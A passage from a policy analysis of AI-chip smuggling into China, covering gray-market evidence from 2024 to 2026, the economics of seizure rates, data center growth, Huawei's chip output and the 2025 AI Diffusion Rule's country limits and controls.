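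The seizure rate at which smuggling stops being profitable also depends on the resale price. If a new rule raised the price in the larger deal by 20%, to $276 million, while the purchase cost stayed the same, this break-even rate would rise from 22% to 35% of shipments.

### The market in 2024

Two newspaper investigations gave the first detailed picture of the trade. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were openly advertising restricted Nvidia chips online. Its reporters contacted 25 of them, and many said they could supply dozens of chips a month. According to a summary by the news site Semafor, buyers could usually get chips within weeks, and some sellers offered eight-chip servers for around $300,000, or $37,500 a chip. These quantities could supply a start-up or a small research institution, but not a large technology company.

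Some smuggling methods were simple. Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions* retells the Journal's account of a 26-year-old Chinese student who packed six Nvidia processors in his luggage in Singapore in the fall of 2023. He earned $100 for each processor, and each was worth tens of thousands of dollars.

The New York Times found a larger trade a month later. Its reporters visited an electronics market in Shenzhen, where one vendor offered delivery in two weeks and another said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. One delivery of servers, worth $103 million and containing more than 2,000 chips, went from Hong Kong to mainland China in the spring. The reporters also found that more than a dozen organizations with ties to the Chinese state had bought restricted chips. They found no evidence that the chips in the markets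 had come directly from Nvidia, which said it could not track its products after selling them.

That August, the technology news site The Information described an order for about 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. As Grunewald and Fist retell it, a company in eastern China hired a broker in Malaysia, who helped it set up a shell company there with its own website and email address. The broker then rented space in a local data center and put the chips there in case Nvidia sent someone to check. Some weeks later, the chips went to China. Epoch AI adds that the buyer was a maker of electrical appliances, and that the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia.

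Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites themselves and found 132 listings for restricted chips, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives nearly 100,000 chips. But many sellers gave no figure and some listings were probably fake, so the search is better evidence that the chips were easy to find than of how many there were.

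Trade records point to much smaller shipments. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, slightly less than the 2024 price of one eight-chip server. The count includes only shipments that C4ADS could identify. Some sellers interviewed by reporters labeled their servers as tea or toys, which leaves no trade record of the chips.

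### How the forecast compares

Smuggling grew in 2024, as forecast. Three orders reported that year, of about 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, total 9,200 if the traders told reporters the truth. That is far more than the few hundred chips estimated for all of 2023, and almost three-quarters of CNAS's median forecast of 12,500 for 2024. Grunewald and Fist later estimated the year's total at around 140,000, about 11 times the CNAS forecast. Their estimate also comes from a model, but the reported orders alone make it very likely that the forecast was too low.

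The orders were also larger than Grunewald and Aird had expected. They had assumed that each shell company would buy about 100 chips a year, or 1,000 at the upper end, because bigger orders would attract attention. The Malaysian order was more than twice the upper figure, and the chips passed an inspection because they were displayed in rented data center space, a tactic from the cloud company route.

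CNAS had expected growing demand from the Chinese state to lead to more formal smuggling networks. Reporters in 2024 mostly met private traders and brokers, who sold to companies as well as state-linked institutions. Their orders were still small compared with the needs of the largest training runs. The run described earlier, which takes 90 days on 100,000 H100s, would take about five years on 4,800.

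### The rule or the demand for chips

Smuggling requires both a buyer who wants a chip and a rule that stops the buyer from getting it legally, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of it each caused. It is more useful to ask how much smuggling there would have been in 2024 if the H800 had remained legal.

High prices alone don't show that the rule was responsible. In mid-2023, according to press reports collected by Grunewald and Aird, restricted A100s sold in China for 91% more than the normal retail price. The A800 sold for about 140% more, even though it was still legal there. Chinese companies, like companies everywhere, were competing for too few chips.

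The low volume of smuggling in 2023 suggests that the October 2023 rule mattered a great deal. Demand had already soared and the A100 and H100 were already banned, yet the best estimates put smuggling at only hundreds of chips. Buyers had a good lawful alternative in Nvidia's China-specific A800 and H800, and Chinese technology companies had recently ordered $5 billion worth of them. The October rule required a license for any that Nvidia had not yet delivered.

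The H20 filled only part of the gap. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million of them to China in 2024, equal to about 150,000 H100s by TPP. Nvidia could have used the same silicon to make a million H800s, equal to a million H100s. The difference, equivalent to about 850,000 H100s, left a large unmet demand for training chips.

The supply of H100s also changed between 2023 and 2024. CNAS cites a report that Nvidia would ship about 550,000 of them in 2023, mostly to American companies, so distributors in Southeast Asia had few to divert. By 2024 smugglers could deliver in weeks, and Grunewald and Fist found that they charged not much more than lawful buyers in the United States paid. More H100s outside China would have made smuggling easier under the old rule too, but few buyers would have needed a smuggled H100 while they could legally buy the H800.

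The timing is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. The $103 million delivery was in April 2024, about five months after the rule took effect, but reporters were also paying more attention by then. Grunewald and Fist also point to Nvidia's sales to Singapore, which rose sharply soon after the ban on the A800 and H800 and made up 18% of the company's revenue in its 2024 figures. This is weak evidence, because Nvidia says customers used Singapore for billing and that less than 2% of its revenue came from chips shipped there. The press investigations began too late to show whether gray market prices or sales jumped in November 2023.

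The October 2023 rule probably explains why so many buyers turned to smugglers instead of Nvidia, while demand for AI and the growing supply of H100s explain how large the trade could become. Grunewald and Fist likewise say the incentive to smuggle rose substantially both because of the rule and because AI companies had begun planning ever larger computing sites.

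## 2024 to 2026: what larger training clusters do to the incentive to smuggle

In September 2024, the largest known AI data center had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s. Less than two years later, the largest had the power of about 1.1 million. Larger sites could make smuggling more profitable, because Chinese companies that want to keep up need chips they cannot lawfully buy. They could also make smuggling harder, because the newest systems come in racks the size of a wardrobe and the biggest sites are visible in satellite images.

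### How fast the largest sites have grown

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Computing performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power requirements doubled every year. The leading system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips. Its hardware cost $7 billion, and it required 300 megawatts.

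The computing power of the world's largest site has grown a little faster since August 2024. Epoch AI found that it has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year. The estimate is based on only ten record-holders, and when Epoch AI simulated errors in its data, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year.

| Date | Largest site | Computing power (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 100,000 |
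| February 2025 | Colossus 1 (xAI) | 200,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (xAI) | 1.1 million |
| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

Epoch AI published these figures in June 2026, so the last two rows are projections. It expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

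The ranking by electricity is slightly different, because some chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 has about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. By comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The data center figures leave out cooling, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

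The owner of a large data center can divide it among many jobs and customers, or link it to other sites for a single job, so a large data center is not necessarily one training cluster.

Chip sales have grown more slowly than the largest training cluster. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

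### Chinese sites

The largest known sites in China have about a tenth of the computing power of Colossus 2. Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100e in January 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) of December 5, a site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, has about 108,000, with 341,000 planned. The site may serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and is part of a 10-gigawatt building program by the data center operator VNET.

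DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, as TechNode (2026) reports from a Bloomberg story. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* puts the site at roughly one gigawatt, with partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The 160,000 chips would fill only part of the site and amount to about 81,000 H100e, since each has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100.

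A gigawatt in China therefore supports less computing power than a gigawatt in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's own data center in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Colossus 2 needs about 0.86 kilowatts per H100e. At those rates, a gigawatt supports about 480,000 H100e on Huawei chips and 1.16 million on Nvidia's newest chips.

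In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire writes that American cloud companies also spend about seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors. McGuire attributes the difference mainly to China's lack of chips. If that is right, many Chinese companies have money to spend on AI chips but cannot do so lawfully, and smugglers can compete for that money.

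### How many chips Huawei can make

McGuire wrote the CFR analysis after the US government announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales to China. He modeled Huawei's output under median assumptions and under deliberately aggressive ones. Newer estimates suggest that the aggressive assumptions were about right for 2025.

| Year | CFR, median case | CFR, aggressive case | Newer estimates |
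|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 chips | 800,000 chips | about 800,000 |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | |

The newer figures come from Epoch AI, and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has almost the same figure for 2025, 805,000. But doubling the number of chips barely changes the comparison with Nvidia. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei's computing output falls to about 2% of Nvidia's by 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 provide 880,000 H100 equivalents, a little under 4% of the 23 million from Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Huawei's total is also less than the computing power of Colossus 2 alone.

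Part of the problem is that export controls prevent SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips fits 224 million. Huawei could make up for the lower density with larger pieces of silicon, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. If there were 0.2 defects per square centimeter, about 26% of 665-square-millimeter pieces would have no defects, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimeter pieces. Between 2025 and 2026, Huawei shrank the two processing pieces in its chips from about 665 square millimeters to about 400, probably for this reason.

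Memory is the tighter limit for now. The best AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Chinese factories have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch AI breaks down the 1.5 million chips of 2026 by where their memory comes from:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can supply
- 430,000 use HBM from a stockpile of foreign parts, or HBM that smugglers brought in during 2025
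- 240,000 use Chinese HBM
- 80,000 use other smuggled HBM

About a third of Huawei's production depends on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's computing output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The controls on memory have created a second smuggling market, for parts instead of finished chips. Even if smugglers supplied ten times as much HBM as Huawei gets domestically in 2028, which would cost buyers over $40 billion, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

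Huawei's chips are also harder to train on. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them with Huawei's engineers on hand, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek intends to use the 160,000 chips in Inner Mongolia only to run models. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they could get them, for at least the next few years. Domestic chips are therefore a limited alternative to smuggled ones for Chinese companies that run models, and a much poorer one for those that train large models.

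### Prices in China

Larger training clusters can raise R, the resale price in the profit formula for smuggling. If American developers train on ten times as many chips, Chinese developers need more chips to stay competitive and will probably pay more for them. But a global building boom also raises C, the price the smuggler pays, so the reward for smuggling grows only if prices rise faster in China than elsewhere.

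The B300 is Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, and dealers usually sell it in servers of eight. *倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300"), in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), gives a US factory price of about $550,000 per server and tracks the asking price in Shenzhen from April to October 2026. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) adds a figure for November.

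| 2026 | Asking price in China | Multiple of the US price | Seizure rate that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $0.8–1.0 million | 1.5–1.9 | 33–47% |
| September | over $2.2 million | 4.1 | 75% |
| October | over $2.5 million | 4.6 | 78% |
| November | up to $3.4 million | 5–6 | 80–83% |

(The first three rows convert yuan at 6.7 to the dollar, the rate Caijing uses elsewhere in its report. The last column leaves out transport, other costs and penalties.)

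In 2024, smuggled chips sold for about 1.3 times the list price, so smugglers would break even if 23% of their chips were seized. At the October price, they could lose three out of every four servers and still make money.

Cluster growth explains only part of this rise. The record site grows 3.3-fold a year, or about 1.8-fold in six months, while the asking price for a B300 server rose between 2.4- and 3.1-fold from April to October. Reports from the time mostly attribute the higher prices to enforcement. *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (快科技), attributed the June price of over 8 million yuan to a US crackdown on indirect routes into China. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) found that even five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, after the crackdown and a customs freeze.

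A crackdown can raise the price only as far as buyers are willing to pay, so demand still matters. Nobody had to pay $2.5 million for a server in April, when B300s were easier to get, but by October some buyers were apparently willing to. Larger clusters probably raised the most that buyers would pay, and the shortage of smuggled servers moved the price toward that limit.

It is less clear how many people paid such prices. Caijing describes a market crowded with middlemen who had previously run restaurants, sold gold or mined bitcoin. One spent two months looking for B300s without closing a deal. One evening, he and 40 or 50 other middlemen waited outside a Shenzhen hotel where a seller was supposedly staying. The one server he came close to buying was available only to a customer who would also order about eight more for later delivery. When a dozen brokers advertise the same server, each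 adding a margin, the asking price can rise well above what any buyer has paid. The break-even rates for September to November are therefore upper estimates.

### More chips in more places

If smugglers diverted the same share of the world's new computing power every year, the amount smuggled would grow 2.5 times a year, along with sales.

Most of that growth, however, comes from faster chips. Nvidia sold about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is 5.9 million, only 31% more. The number of chips that someone could steal, relabel or resell has grown much more slowly than their combined computing power.

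The location of new chips matters more for smuggling than their total number. Amazon and Meta install hundreds of thousands of chips at their own American sites, where brokers with shell companies have few chances to divert them. But North America's share of the power in large proposed projects fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that one site in Nusajaya, Malaysia, grew from about 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026, and was expected to reach 490,000 in October.

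Nothing in these figures suggests that the Nusajaya site diverts chips. But smugglers' orders are harder to spot in a region with several lawful orders of this size. An order for 5,000 chips from an unknown Southeast Asian cloud company would have stood out in 2023 but would attract much less attention now.

### More computing power in each box

Newer chips help smugglers more directly. The speed of Nvidia's best data center chips has doubled roughly every year and a half, but Del Sozzo and colleagues found that their release prices doubled only about every five years and their power consumption every 15 years. A smuggler can now fit far more computing power in a crate of roughly the same size.

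Epoch AI's conversions imply that a B200, the first widely sold Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5 H100e, and the B300 has much the same 8-bit speed. An eight-chip Blackwell server therefore provides about 20 H100e, up from 8 for an H100 server. Moving 100,000 H100e into China now takes about 5,000 servers instead of 12,500.

The profit per server has grown too, even without the price jump of 2026. In 2024 an H100 server sold in China for around $300,000. At 1.3 times the list price, that left a gross profit of about $69,000. The same markup on a $550,000 B300 server gives $165,000. Grunewald and Aird estimate that using shell companies adds $4,700 per chip, or $37,600 per server, which would take up 54% of the first profit but only 23% of the second. If smugglers' costs depend on how many servers they move, which seems likely for labor, paperwork and bribes, those costs will take a smaller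 share of the profit with each new generation of chips.

This effect is the best supported of the ways the buildout encourages smuggling. It does not depend on the news or on any particular crackdown, and it would continue even if the markup in China stayed the same.

### Systems the size of a rack

Nvidia increasingly sells its best chips in a form that is much harder to smuggle. Its NVL72 system links 72 Blackwell chips in one rack, or about 180 H100e by the same conversion. The rack weighs more than a ton, too much to carry in luggage, and needs liquid cooling. An ordinary office building cannot power or cool it, so the buyer needs a suitable data center, along with spare parts and technicians who know the system.

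Taking the rack apart removes much of its advantage, because each chip can send data to the others at 900 gigabytes a second inside the rack but at about 100 outside it.

So far, smugglers have mostly been able to avoid racks, because Nvidia also sells Blackwell chips in ordinary eight-chip servers, which Kuai Keji and Caijing found on sale. For training, a cluster of these servers works the same way as the H100 clusters of 2024. Racks will limit smuggling only if future chips come mainly in racks, or if the eight-chip versions fall well behind in performance.

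### Sites that satellites can see

A site with a gigawatt of power is hard to hide. Researchers find such sites through news reports, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how they then estimate a site's size from satellite images, partly from its cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as an independent check on what companies report.

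Satellite images show how much heat a building can get rid of, but not who sold the chips inside. Epoch AI infers which chips Chinese sites use partly from what is available in China, so it could easily mistake smuggled Nvidia chips for Huawei chips. Smaller sites may go unnoticed, because Epoch AI mostly tracks data centers that will reach about 100 megawatts, although it uses a lower threshold outside the United States. At Colossus 2's 0.86 kilowatts per H100e, 100 megawatts is enough for 116,000 H100e, more than the largest data center in the world had in September 2024.

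Detection also matters less inside China, where selling smuggled chips is legal. A Chinese company with a conspicuous cluster would mainly risk American sanctions and the loss of suppliers. Nvidia has said that it will not service diverted B300 systems, which is a much more serious problem for the owner of 50,000 chips than for the owner of eight, because some part of a 50,000-chip cluster is always failing.

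Larger diversions are also easier to detect in the countries where smugglers divert the chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of diversion, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. An inspector can notice a gap of about 50,000 chips much more easily than a small distributor's resale of two servers.

### A shrinking share of the frontier

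The largest sites grow so quickly that a given number of smuggled chips soon equals a smaller share of their computing power. In September 2024, smuggled chips totaling 100,000 H100e would have matched the largest site in the world. The same chips would equal 9% of Colossus 2 and less than 3% of the capacity planned for Hyperion in 2028.

Larger training clusters reduce what China can achieve with smuggled chips, but they have little effect on smugglers' profits. A buyer who uses a B300 server to run models for customers can serve just as many customers however large Colossus 2 becomes. Only a developer trying to match the leading American models gets less for its money, and even that developer might respond by ordering more chips.

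Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled into China roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, growing about as fast as the record site. The estimate is highly uncertain, and new US restrictions in 2025 caused some of the increase.

### All the smuggled chips against one site

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Comparing that total with a single site of nearly one gigawatt requires knowing how much power each H100 equivalent needs.

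Colossus in March 2025 is the simplest starting point. It needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate:

660,000 × 1.5 kilowatts = 990 megawatts

All the smuggled chips would then need about as much power as Colossus 2 has today, 946 megawatts. But many of them are Blackwells, which do more work per watt. Two other assumptions give lower estimates.

| Basis for the assumption | Power per H100e | Power for 660,000 H100e |
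|---|---|---|
| Colossus, March 2025 | 1.5 kW | 990 MW |
| Colossus 2, 2026 | 0.86 kW | 570 MW |
| All AI chips sold worldwide | 0.67 kW | 440 MW |

The last row uses The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), which gives more than 10 gigawatts for 15 million H100e, so the true value is somewhat higher. The Colossus 2 figure excludes cooling. Adding 20% to 40% for cooling, as Epoch AI does for most sites, raises the result to between 680 and 800 megawatts.

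Measured by computing power, the chips smuggled over several years would have equaled 1.4 times the largest data center in the world at the end of 2025, New Carlisle, which then had 470,000 H100e. About seven months later, the largest was Colossus 2, and the smuggled total was about 60% of its computing power, with a range from 26% to 145%.

### One large cluster or many small ones

The comparison assumes that someone could put all the smuggled chips in one place, and nobody has reported anything close to that. Vendors in 2024 talked about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and Caijing's brokers in 2026 were looking for single servers. The buyers who bid up the price of five-year-old A100s were presumably not building a frontier training cluster. Some chips may not stay in China, since a Shenzhen vendor mentioned in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026)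 also sells to Russians and Iranians.

Gathering chips from many such sellers would be awkward. In training, a cluster that mixes H100s with B300s runs at the speed of the H100s unless engineers give those slower chips less work. The buyer also needs thousands of matching switches and cables. Each supplier adds another person who could talk to an investigator, which matters to companies that still want to buy from Nvidia lawfully.

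The largest cases suggest more concentration, though. Epoch AI's table of alleged diversion contains about 157,000 chips, and the cases of Megaspeed and a group of employees at the American server maker Supermicro account for 130,000 of them. Most known deals are small, but most of the chips passed through a few large suppliers. One Chinese reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million worth of chips in about three months of 2025. At the average price in that report, that is nearly 10,000 chips, or about 18,000 H100e.

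This evidence does not show where the chips ended up. Prosecutors mainly describe how chips left the lawful supply chain, and reporters mainly meet sellers who advertise. A technology company that arranged its own smuggling would have no reason to advertise, so the public record probably misses the deals that could fill a large cluster. Clusters of several thousand smuggled chips very likely exist, and clusters of tens of thousands are plausible.

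A developer could train a large model with a tenth of the 660,000 H100e. A single cluster of 66,000 H100e would take about 136 days to finish a run that takes 90 days on 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2 could finish the same run in a little over eight days.

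## January to May 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule and its national limits on computing power

In 2024, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could have bought 66,000 H100s without a US license, because the October 2023 rule had left Malaysia off its country list. The company could then have legally rented the chips to a Chinese developer, or someone could have diverted them to China. Sales to some other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, did need a license, but the rule set no limit on how many chips each country could receive.

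The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to deal with both routes in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, gave companies until May 15 to comply. Earlier controls rested on the view that even a few advanced chips could help the Chinese military, whereas this rule dealt with large numbers of chips in friendly or neutral countries. Harithas (2025) explains in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that officials could not police every data center, so they wanted fewer surplus chips in places from which the chips might reach China.

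### Three groups of countries

The rule required a license to send high-end chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on where the buyer was located and where its parent company was based.

- **Close partners.** Companies from Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan could buy any number of chips for use in those countries without a license, after a one-time certification.
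- **Arms-embargoed countries and Macau.** Applications for China, Russia, Iran and the rest still faced a presumption of denial.
- **Everyone else.** This middle group had roughly 150 countries, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. The new limits applied here.

The certification required buyers in partner countries to promise not to rent any company from outside the partner group enough computing power to train a model with 10^26 operations. A Chinese developer could still rent chips from these buyers for smaller jobs.

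### The limits in chips

BIS set the limits in TPP, added up over all the chips in question. Dividing by the H100's TPP of 15,832 converts them into H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700

The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounds these figures to 50,000 and 1,700 advanced chips.

| Allowance in the middle group | TPP (millions) | H100s |
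|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 | 1,700 |
| National limit, total for 2025–2027 | 790 | 49,900 |
| National limit after an agreement with Washington | 1,580 | 99,800 |
| Trusted local company, per country, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| The same, during 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The national limit excluded chips exported before 2025, small orders and, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, everything that went to companies with trusted status. Other buyers had a presumption of approval until their country reached its limit, after which BIS would refuse further applications. Lost or broken chips stopped counting toward the limit, so a dealer who diverted chips and reported them lost would have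 made room for more unless BIS checked.

Companies from the United States and partner countries could apply for a trusted status that was valid almost worldwide. They could then put up to 25% of their AI computing power outside the partner group, with no more than 7% in any one country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore install up to 70,000 in Malaysia, which was more than the national limit.

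Companies from the middle group could apply for a narrower status, which gave them a separate allowance in each country. Five such companies in Malaysia could together have had 1.6 million H100s there in 2027, or 32 times the national limit. To qualify, companies had to meet strict security standards, and they could expect close questions about Chinese suppliers. The national limit was mainly a way to push large buyers into this vetting. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, which would have been more than two and a half times the national limit even if all of them had been H100s. A company buying on that scale would probably have needed trusted status.

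The small-order allowance was a weaker point. Two of the smuggling deals reported in 2024 involved about 2,000 and 2,400 chips, so the buyers could have stayed within the allowance by using two shell companies instead of one. To use the allowance, the exporter had to sell directly to the buyer instead of through a distributor, send BIS the buyer's certification within 30 days, and report in advance any shipment equal to about 200 H100s or more. These terms were still stricter than before for Malaysia, where a local buyer had needed no license, but looser for Vietnam, where every such sale had needed one.

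### Where the figures came from

BIS based the schedule for trusted local companies on the size of cluster it expected developers to need for the largest models, and set each allowance about 12 months, or one generation, behind that forecast. The allowances of 120,000 H100s for early 2026 and 320,000 for early 2027 therefore suggest that BIS expected the leading cluster to have about 120,000 in early 2025 and 320,000 in early 2026.

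The largest sites were bigger than forecast. Colossus had 200,000 H100s in February 2025, and New Carlisle had the equivalent of 470,000 that December. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because an entire site does not necessarily work on one training run. The forecast growth rate was about right, though. A trusted company's allowance would have equaled 20% of the largest site in February 2025, 21% in December and 20% in July 2026. It would have run about 16 months behind the largest site instead of 12.

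BIS explained the national limit less precisely, writing that it would let countries develop any AI model short of the frontier. Expected chip production seems to have had little influence on the limit. If all 150 or so countries had used their full limits, they would have bought 7.5 million H100s, about half of all the AI computing power sold worldwide up to early 2026. The limit mattered only in the few countries with very large plans, such as Malaysia, which Harithas notes was on course to have the world's third-largest data center industry by 2026.

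The percentages for American companies, by contrast, closely matched the existing distribution of capacity, and the rule would mostly have kept it in place. Harithas cites SemiAnalysis data showing that more than half of AI data center capacity was already in the United States, and more than three-quarters was either there or in partner countries.

### A fixed limit and growing training runs

The national limit equaled half of Colossus in late 2024 and a quarter of it by February 2025. Developers were already planning much larger sites. SemiAnalysis projected more than ten campuses of around a gigawatt each in the United States within two years. At Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a gigawatt can power about 670,000 H100s, or 13 times the national limit. By July 2026, the limit would have been less than 5% of Colossus 2.

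A country could still have trained a substantial model within its limit. With all 50,000 H100s in one cluster, running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, a run of 10^26 operations takes:

10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40) ≈ 5.1 million seconds

That is about two months. A run ten times larger would take 19 months. The limit would have kept a country behind the frontier only because competitors would have advanced in that time.

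Harithas makes a related argument that the limit shrinks with each generation of chips, because the same TPP allows 50,000 H100s but only 21,987 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,192 of its GB300s. This decline is mostly an effect of counting chips, since the 13,192 GB300s have the same total TPP as the 50,000 H100s. The country has fewer chips but the same computing power by BIS's measure.

A country that wanted to train at 8 bits would have lost a third of its allowance by buying the newest chips. The GB300, like the B300, reaches its high TPP only at 4 bits. At 8 bits it is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 13,192 GB300s have the computing power of about 33,000 H100s.

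BIS allowed for growth in several ways. The limit for trusted companies was scheduled to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, a government could double its national limit by giving security assurances, and officials planned annual reviews of the limits for later years. But the basic national limit and the small-order allowance would stay the same for three years.

### The control on model weights

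Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training, and can more easily remove its safeguards. BIS therefore added a worldwide license requirement for the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS reviewed applications for recipients from outside the United States and the partner countries under a presumption of denial. Companies from inside that group could store weights in most other countries if the data center met security standards.

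BIS used the number of training operations as a rough measure of a model's capability. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because smaller models were already stored worldwide, and because government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The control also covered foreign models trained on chips subject to US rules, so a French developer could not avoid it by training in France.

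Open models were exempt. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. The threshold for closed models would also rise as open models improved beyond it. If a developer would need 3 × 10^26 operations to match the best open model, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would need no license, because anyone trying to steal it could download a better open model instead.

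None of this stopped foreign customers from using the models over the internet. Harithas worried that countries in the middle group would turn to open models to escape the control, and that this would give more influence to China, the largest contributor of such models.

### The rule for chip factories

BIS published a second rule the same week, aimed at diversion before a chip is finished. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described how a customer could avoid the 2023 warning sign, which applied to chips with more than 50 billion transistors, by ordering a chip with slightly fewer and then hiring a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeds the performance limits. The factory might have no right to examine the design, and even with the design, its engineers could find it hard to judge the chip's performance.

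A factory always knows which manufacturing process it is using, however. Under the new rule it had to presume that any processor made with a 16-nanometer process or better was an upper-tier data center chip, which needed a license for every destination. There were three main ways to overcome the presumption:

- BIS had approved the chip's designer.
- An approved packaging company handled the chip and could confirm its transistor count.
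- The designer was "authorized", meaning that it was based in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, had no parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, and agreed to supply information that the factory would pass on to BIS.

From April 2026, designers that wanted to count as authorized also had to apply for full approval.

### The case for the rule and the objections

BIS argued that exporting the most advanced chips or models carries some risk of theft or diversion, even when the buyer is an ally. It also saw drawbacks to keeping them at home, because American developers needed sites abroad and foreign companies would find uses that Americans would not. BIS argued that a gradual spread would give governments time to understand each generation of models before the largest clusters and the most advanced model weights became widespread. The White House added the commercial aim of ensuring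 that "the world's AI runs on American rails", and said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to need no license.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, supported the rule in a 2025 submission, arguing that it would help preserve the American lead in computing power and keep powerful AI infrastructure out of China's reach. Anthropic competes with foreign developers whose access to chips the rule would have limited.

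The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked for a fundamental rethink of the rule. Its members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue and include Nvidia, which had publicly called the rule misguided. The association complained that BIS had written the rule without formally consulting the industry. The White House said officials had spent ten months talking to companies, members of Congress and allies, which could have happened without a formal consultation.

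One objection was that every country in the middle group had the same limit. India and Luxembourg could each have received up to 50,000 H100s, or one for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 13 Luxembourgers. India could have received many more through trusted companies that met American conditions. BIS never explained why the basic limit ignored population or demand.

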